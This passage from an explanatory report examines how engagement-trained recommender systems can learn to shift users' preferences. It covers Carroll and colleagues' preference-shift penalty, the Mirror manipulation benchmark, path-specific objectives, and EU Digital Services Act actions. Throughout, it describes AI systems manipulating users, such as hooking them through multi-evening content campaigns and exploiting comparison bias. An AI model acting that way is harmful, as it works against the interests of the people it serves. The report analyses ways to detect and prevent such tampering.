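Everyone needs to see the same clips in the second stage because exploration can also raise later viewing. If the app learned from the sourdough clips that Alice likes bread and Bob doesn't, it could serve both of them better afterwards without having changed either. Showing everyone the same clips prevents the app from using what it learned to choose clips for each person.

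A system that holds back tempting clips to stop people quitting could also lose viewing now and gain it later, so the researchers would have to compare what people choose as well as how long they watch. A single positive result could be a coincidence, since an inaccurate recommender might show unpopular clips that happen to change people. The evidence of tampering would be much stronger if the app repeatedly gave up immediate viewing with users whose tastes could change, but not with similar users whose tastes could not.

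None of the experiments on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X made this comparison. They compared whole feeds or altered them according to the researchers' own rules, and did not test whether the platform's system was giving up engagement to change a user. YouTube's comparison of short-term and long-term ranking could have been a starting point, but the two groups did not receive the same recommendations afterwards.

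Among experiments on live platforms, Google's advertising studies come closest to testing whether a recommender manipulates its users. Their method can detect whether groups who were shown different things still behave differently once everyone sees the same thing, and it is sensitive enough to inform business decisions. But Google used it to measure the effects of changes its engineers had made, not to check whether a trained recommender had learned to manipulate users by itself. A video platform could run that check on its own recommender, and outsiders would not necessarily know if it did.

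## How could tampering be detected or prevented?

A live experiment can detect tampering only after people have used the system for weeks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al.) proposes a way to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users. Preventing tampering requires removing the long horizon, the strong actions or the detailed user model that makes it worthwhile. All of these also have good uses, so every safeguard sacrifices some benefits.

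### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

The method starts from a log of what each user saw and what she chose. Preferences don't appear in the log, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects them to choices. If a list contains equal numbers of each kind of item, a user with preferences $u$ chooses item $x$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u}$$

where $x^{\top} u$ is the item's value to her and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the better item. If $\beta$ is 1 and Dana picks bread over pasta three times out of four, bread must be worth about 1.1 more to her than pasta, since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3.

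They then train a neural network on many such logs. The network uses everything a user has seen and chosen so far to estimate what she will want at the next step. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logs. To predict well, the network has to learn how recommendations change preferences, even though the logs don't record preferences.

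The trained network can stand in for real users. The new recommender offers a list, the network and the choice rule produce a choice, and the simulation adds the list and the choice to the user's history before the next round. After many rounds, the company has a forecast of what each user would want under a system that nobody has used yet.

It still has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining that directly. They name some "safe shifts" that they trust to be fairly harmless, and measure how far the forecast departs from them:

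$$D = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ under the recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what she wants by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what she would want after a safe shift. The distance is large if she values the items she chooses only because the recommender has changed her.

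One option is to treat the user's initial preferences as the safe ones. With the tastes the sourdough campaign gives her, Dana watches 385 minutes of bread clips in thirty evenings. With her old tastes, she would have watched the same clips for 60 minutes, so the distance is 325 minutes. The distance is zero for thirty evenings of pasta.

Every change is suspect under that option, so Carroll and colleagues also compare the user with who she would have become if the recommender had picked its lists at random. They call the change under random lists her "natural" preference shift. If a random feed would have got Dana hooked on bread after twenty evenings, the distance falls to 195 minutes.

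Both versions count only the items that the user chooses. If months of pasta clips left Dana with no interest in elections, the distance would still be zero, because she never chose an election clip.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders to avoid unsafe shifts. To ordinary engagement, they added the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences and their value under her natural ones, all with equal weight. The table gives the scores when the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences. (The published totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded columns.)

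| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By total score, the RL recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised RL recommender. The second gap is partly by design, because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise this total. The penalty also cut the RL system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that launches a new system for a gain of 0.45% would probably disagree.

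The penalty can also outweigh the incentive to change users without removing it. Suppose a random feed would not change Dana's tastes. Once she is hooked, an evening of sourdough scores 15 by her new tastes and 2 by each of the two safe standards, for a total of 19, while pasta totals 18. Each of the five evenings needed to hook her loses 12 points. Hooking her therefore still produces a higher cumulative score, but from the sixty-sixth evening instead of the eighth. Raising the weight on both safe standards from 1 to 1.2 would prevent this, however many evenings were counted.

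Carroll and colleagues simulated the users in this experiment and chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate them. The experiment represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130°, but users whose tastes were near 270° chose most consistently, which made them easier to please. Users could also adapt their preferences to what they expected the system to offer. The RL recommender drove users to a single region of the circle, and the myopic recommender pushed them towards the same region less strongly. Users drifted the other way when recommendations were random.

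A company never sees its users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the learned user model. In the simulation, the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the manipulative one. For the unpenalised RL system trained on the model's simulated users, the estimated total score was 7.17 and the true score was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52.

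Real users would add further errors. The choice rule depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value, so Dana's choices would look the same whether she had come to like bread more or had only become more decisive. The log must also contain enough variety to show how people respond to unusual recommendations. It often won't, because sequences such as five sourdough evenings in a row are rare.

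The method measures preference shifts regardless of their cause, so a large distance alone doesn't establish tampering. But a company could use the same simulator to run the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, by also training recommenders on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed. A consistent difference between the two sets of recommenders would be evidence of tampering, at least with the simulated users.

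### More clicks, fewer favourites

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, ask whether a recommender that gets more clicks does so because it understands its users better. Their benchmark, Mirror, has four stages. Each simulated user first scores every document separately, before any recommender can influence her. Mixtures of simple recommendation strategies, ranging from mild to manipulative, then interact with the users to produce training data. Next, the algorithm under test trains on that data and recommends documents to the users. Finally, the benchmark compares what the users clicked with what they favoured at the start.

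Zhu and colleagues propose two metrics. The Manipulation Score is based on the idea that a recommender is manipulating people if they click more but a smaller proportion of their clicks goes to documents they originally favoured. Suppose Dana clicks on ten clips under one system, including eight original favourites, and on fourteen under another, including seven. The second system gets more clicks, but the proportion going to Dana's original favourites is 50% instead of 80%. The other metric, Preference Shift, measures how far people's underlying preferences have moved in the long run.

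Across four simulated settings, two with hand-written user behaviour and two with behaviour learned from data, algorithms that got more clicks also tended to manipulate more. Some of this manipulation didn't depend on long horizons. Algorithms that consider a whole list at once learned to exploit comparison bias, the tendency to pick an item after seeing similar but worse alternatives. For example, placing a mediocre bread clip between two bad ones can lead Dana to click it tonight. This doesn't change what she wants, so it counts as manipulation in Zhu and colleagues' sense but isn't user tampering.

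Algorithms that used people's recent behaviour shifted preferences further than those that didn't. Algorithms trained on logs from a more manipulative recommender also became more manipulative. A company that replaces a harmful recommender but trains the new one on the old one's logs may therefore keep some of the manipulation, and inspecting the new system's objective would not reveal it.

The benchmark can count against a recommender that helps users discover new interests, which is when recommendation is most useful. If Dana had never heard of Ethiopian cooking, she might give a clip about it a low score at the start and love it later, and the metrics would treat that change as a fault. Real users also can't score a catalogue of billions of videos one by one, although a platform could ask about a sample, much as Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets.

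### Shortening the horizon

A company can remove the reward for multi-step campaigns by making its recommender myopic. Users' preferences will still change, because feedback loops shift them without any planning. Selecting among several myopic versions can also bring back the incentive for such campaigns.

A short horizon also rules out plans that are good for users. Boutilier and colleagues' recommender had to plan ahead to keep a niche creator on the platform, and Google showed fewer advertisements once it counted their long-term effects. In Carroll and colleagues' results, the penalised RL system scored 16.05 and the penalised myopic one 12.90. A recommender that has to keep people's preferences within safe limits can do so better if its training accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. A general ban on long horizons is therefore hard to defend, although it remains the easiest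 rule to check.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to keep the long horizon and remove only the reward for changing people. They call a part of the world "delicate" if what we want for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are a good example, since few people would trust a company to specify which political views its users should hold.

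In the causal diagram, a recommendation can raise later rewards either directly or by way of the user's preferences. A path-specific objective cuts the second route. It scores an action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

which is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate variables $Z$ take the values they would have had after some default action $\bar a$.

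Suppose the default is pasta. To score sourdough for Monday, the app works out how much Dana would watch in the following weeks if her tastes developed as they would after pasta. The app then counts the two minutes she would watch sourdough on Monday, but not any extra viewing later because sourdough changed her tastes. She would watch pasta for six minutes on Monday, so the app recommends pasta.

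The app can still respond to changes it did not seek. If a friend gets Dana into baking, her current tastes become the starting point for the next decision, and the app can recommend bread. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream. A long path leads to a reward of 1, and a short path leads to a reward of 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the second agent sometimes acts at random and knocks the person into the river that way, it will then take the short path. Similarly, an app that hooked Dana during a random trial would keep showing her bread.

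The designers also have to estimate how preferences would develop after the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how preferences normally evolve, or holding the current preferences fixed. They tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation by changing the score that the outer loop uses to select recommenders. All three slowed the drift in readers' preferences by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

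None of the methods stopped the drift, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even a completely random recommender changed them somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if people are "stable", meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm them. They think political preferences might be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. They also say the method would fail if the content that someone finds most interesting today happens to radicalise her.

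More fundamentally, experiments can't measure these effects over more than one time step. Scoring five evenings of sourdough requires knowing how Dana would respond on Saturday if she had seen all those bread clips but had the tastes of someone who had seen pasta. No randomised trial could produce that combination, so the designers need a causal model of the user, along with assumptions that their data can't fully test. If the model is wrong about what shapes Dana's tastes, the objective may still reward the app for changing them.

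Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a system may fairly earn loyalty by being good. A recommender that Kuaishou trained this way could still learn to bring people back by building a habit.

### Whose preferences are natural?

Both Carroll and colleagues' penalty and some versions of the path-specific objective depend on how a person would have developed without the recommender. A random feed is a strange substitute for that, because nobody used one before recommenders existed and people tend to abandon services that recommend at random. A random sample of a platform's videos also reflects what creators have learned to make for the old algorithm, so if half the catalogue is angry, a user's growing anger will look like natural development.

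Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would ask how a person's preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything. They admit that no data on such people can exist, so they offer the random feed as an approximation. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders, possibly including one that introduced thousands of people to a good new hobby.

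### Weakening the actions

Another approach is to limit what the system can do to people without changing its objective. European regulators have begun with features that keep people watching. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission thought rewarding users with an endless supply of new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". It wanted TikTok to switch off infinite scroll after a time, add effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender, as reported in Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

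Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission issued similar preliminary findings in July about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission had also opened proceedings against the shopping site Shein over points and other rewards for activity. Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She argues that it comes from the combination of interface, user data and algorithm, so removing one feature may not be enough.

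The sourdough example suggests the same. Suppose autoplay kept Dana on each early sourdough series for five minutes instead of two, and made no difference to pasta. The campaign would then overtake pasta on the sixth evening instead of the eighth. Without autoplay, and with a rule against showing bread two evenings in a row, it would overtake on the fifteenth, assuming the effects of bread clips didn't fade in between. With these limits, a system that counts only a week of viewing would not gain from hooking Dana, but one that counts a month would. The rule would also limit devoted bakers to seeing bread every other evening.

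Some experimental evidence supports limiting the volume of generated content. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders lost their advantage over coached debaters when they were held to roughly human length and speed. But someone who asks an assistant to explain a mortgage may need a long answer quickly. A company could apply the limit only to conversations in which the assistant recommends something, if it could identify them.

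The Digital Services Act already bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would go further. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes planned safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, particularly to influence what they buy.

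A rule about sensitive data may miss much of the manipulation of vulnerable people, because a system can recognise them by other signs. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, did so from a favourite colour. A regulator would have to test how the system treats different people, which is harder than checking which data it uses.

### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. The European Commission can designate a service as very large if 10% of the EU population visits it monthly (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox to its list, along with ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

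A feed that treats everyone alike makes it much harder for an app to gain from influencing a susceptible minority. If the app keeps a record of each user, it can go back to pasta after five evenings for those who aren't susceptible, so a thirty-evening campaign gains minutes overall if more than 9% of users are susceptible, like Dana. Without individual records, the app has to keep showing sourdough to everyone. It gains 205 minutes from each susceptible user and loses 120 from each of the others, so the campaign gains minutes overall only if more than 37% are susceptible. A uniform feed therefore offers little protection against an influence that works on most people.

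The option also has to be usable. Shortly before the Dutch general election of October 2025, a Dutch court ruled that Facebook and Instagram were using a prohibited "dark pattern" by putting users back on the profiled timeline whenever they closed the app or website. The court gave Meta two weeks to provide a direct and simple way to opt out and to make users' choice last (TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic timelines*). In May 2026, the Irish regulator opened two investigations into the same platforms. One concerns whether users can easily find the choice, and the other whether the design deceives or manipulates them out of making it (Carolan, 2026, *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*).

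The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (adopted September 2026) add that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. Platforms should also stop collecting data to profile someone while she uses the non-profiled feed. Otherwise Dana's profile would still be up to date when she switched back.

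People who give up profiling lose some of its benefits. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, for example, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. Switching an algorithm off also doesn't necessarily undo its effects, as the experiment on X showed.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act because the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it the feed shows them, even when the subject is sadness or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists possible remedies, including giving more weight to what users say they want, testing the algorithm regularly, and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. If the Commission confirms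 its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok told Reuters that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" (Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

The Commission's complaint is about a feedback loop and whether TikTok assessed and reduced the risks from it. The Commission can therefore act without showing that the system has an incentive to change people, let alone that it has learned to do so. This makes the law easier to enforce, but a platform could comply and still have a system that tampers.

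Dropping viewing time as the objective would help people who can't stop watching things they regret, but it would do less to prevent tampering. Once Dana is hooked, she will sincerely say that she wants bread. A system with a long horizon that maximises how well it gives users what they say they want would gain by changing what they want, just as one that maximises viewing time would.

### Who has to switch it off?

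The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let adults turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament think this wrongly puts the burden on users. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objects that the apps are designed to undermine the personal choice that an off switch depends on. Her group wants feeds to come without personalised recommendations by default, and addictive features to be on only for people who ask for them. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights also argues that the plan leaves too much to users.

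This is a strong objection to any safeguard that people must find and choose for themselves, because those who most need it may be the least likely to use it. The alternative would inconvenience people who like their personalised feed, since they would have to ask for it back. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

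### What users can do themselves

A user who knows that an app learns from her behaviour can try to change what it shows her by behaving differently. Suppose an app has two kinds of clip, tempting and useful, and shows Dana the kind with the higher average viewing time over its last ten showings. She watches tempting clips for five minutes each and useful ones for three. If she skips five tempting clips in a row, their average falls to 2.5 minutes and the app switches to useful ones.

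But steering an app also requires the user to plan ahead. Suppose each skip takes two points of effort, and each useful clip is worth one point more to her than a tempting one. She loses ten points over five skips before she gains anything, so she has a net gain only after more than ten useful clips. Someone who thinks no further than the end of the evening will keep watching, and the app will treat this as evidence that she likes what she sees.

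A button can make steering much easier. If pressing "not interested" lost Dana two points and counted as five skips, she would make up the loss after two useful clips. TikTok has such a button, but according to Qazinform, the Commission's preliminary view is that it isn't effective enough because the algorithm still prioritizes viewing time over what users say. A user who wants to undo an algorithm's influence may also have to unfollow accounts that she found through it.

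The more people try to steer their feeds, the less their clicks reveal about their tastes, which makes tampering harder to detect. Carroll and colleagues' choice rule assumes that people pick what they currently prefer. If Dana skips a clip she would enjoy so that she sees fewer like it, the model will wrongly register a change in her tastes.

If users might leave when they notice manipulation, an app can sometimes score higher by not manipulating them. Suppose Dana would delete the app after the tenth evening if she noticed the manipulation. The sourdough campaign would then yield only 85 minutes, compared with 180 from pasta over the month. If the chance of her noticing is above about 68%, an app scored over thirty evenings does better by leaving her tastes alone. An app scored over only ten evenings would still gain 25 minutes from the campaign, because she would leave too late to affect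 its score.
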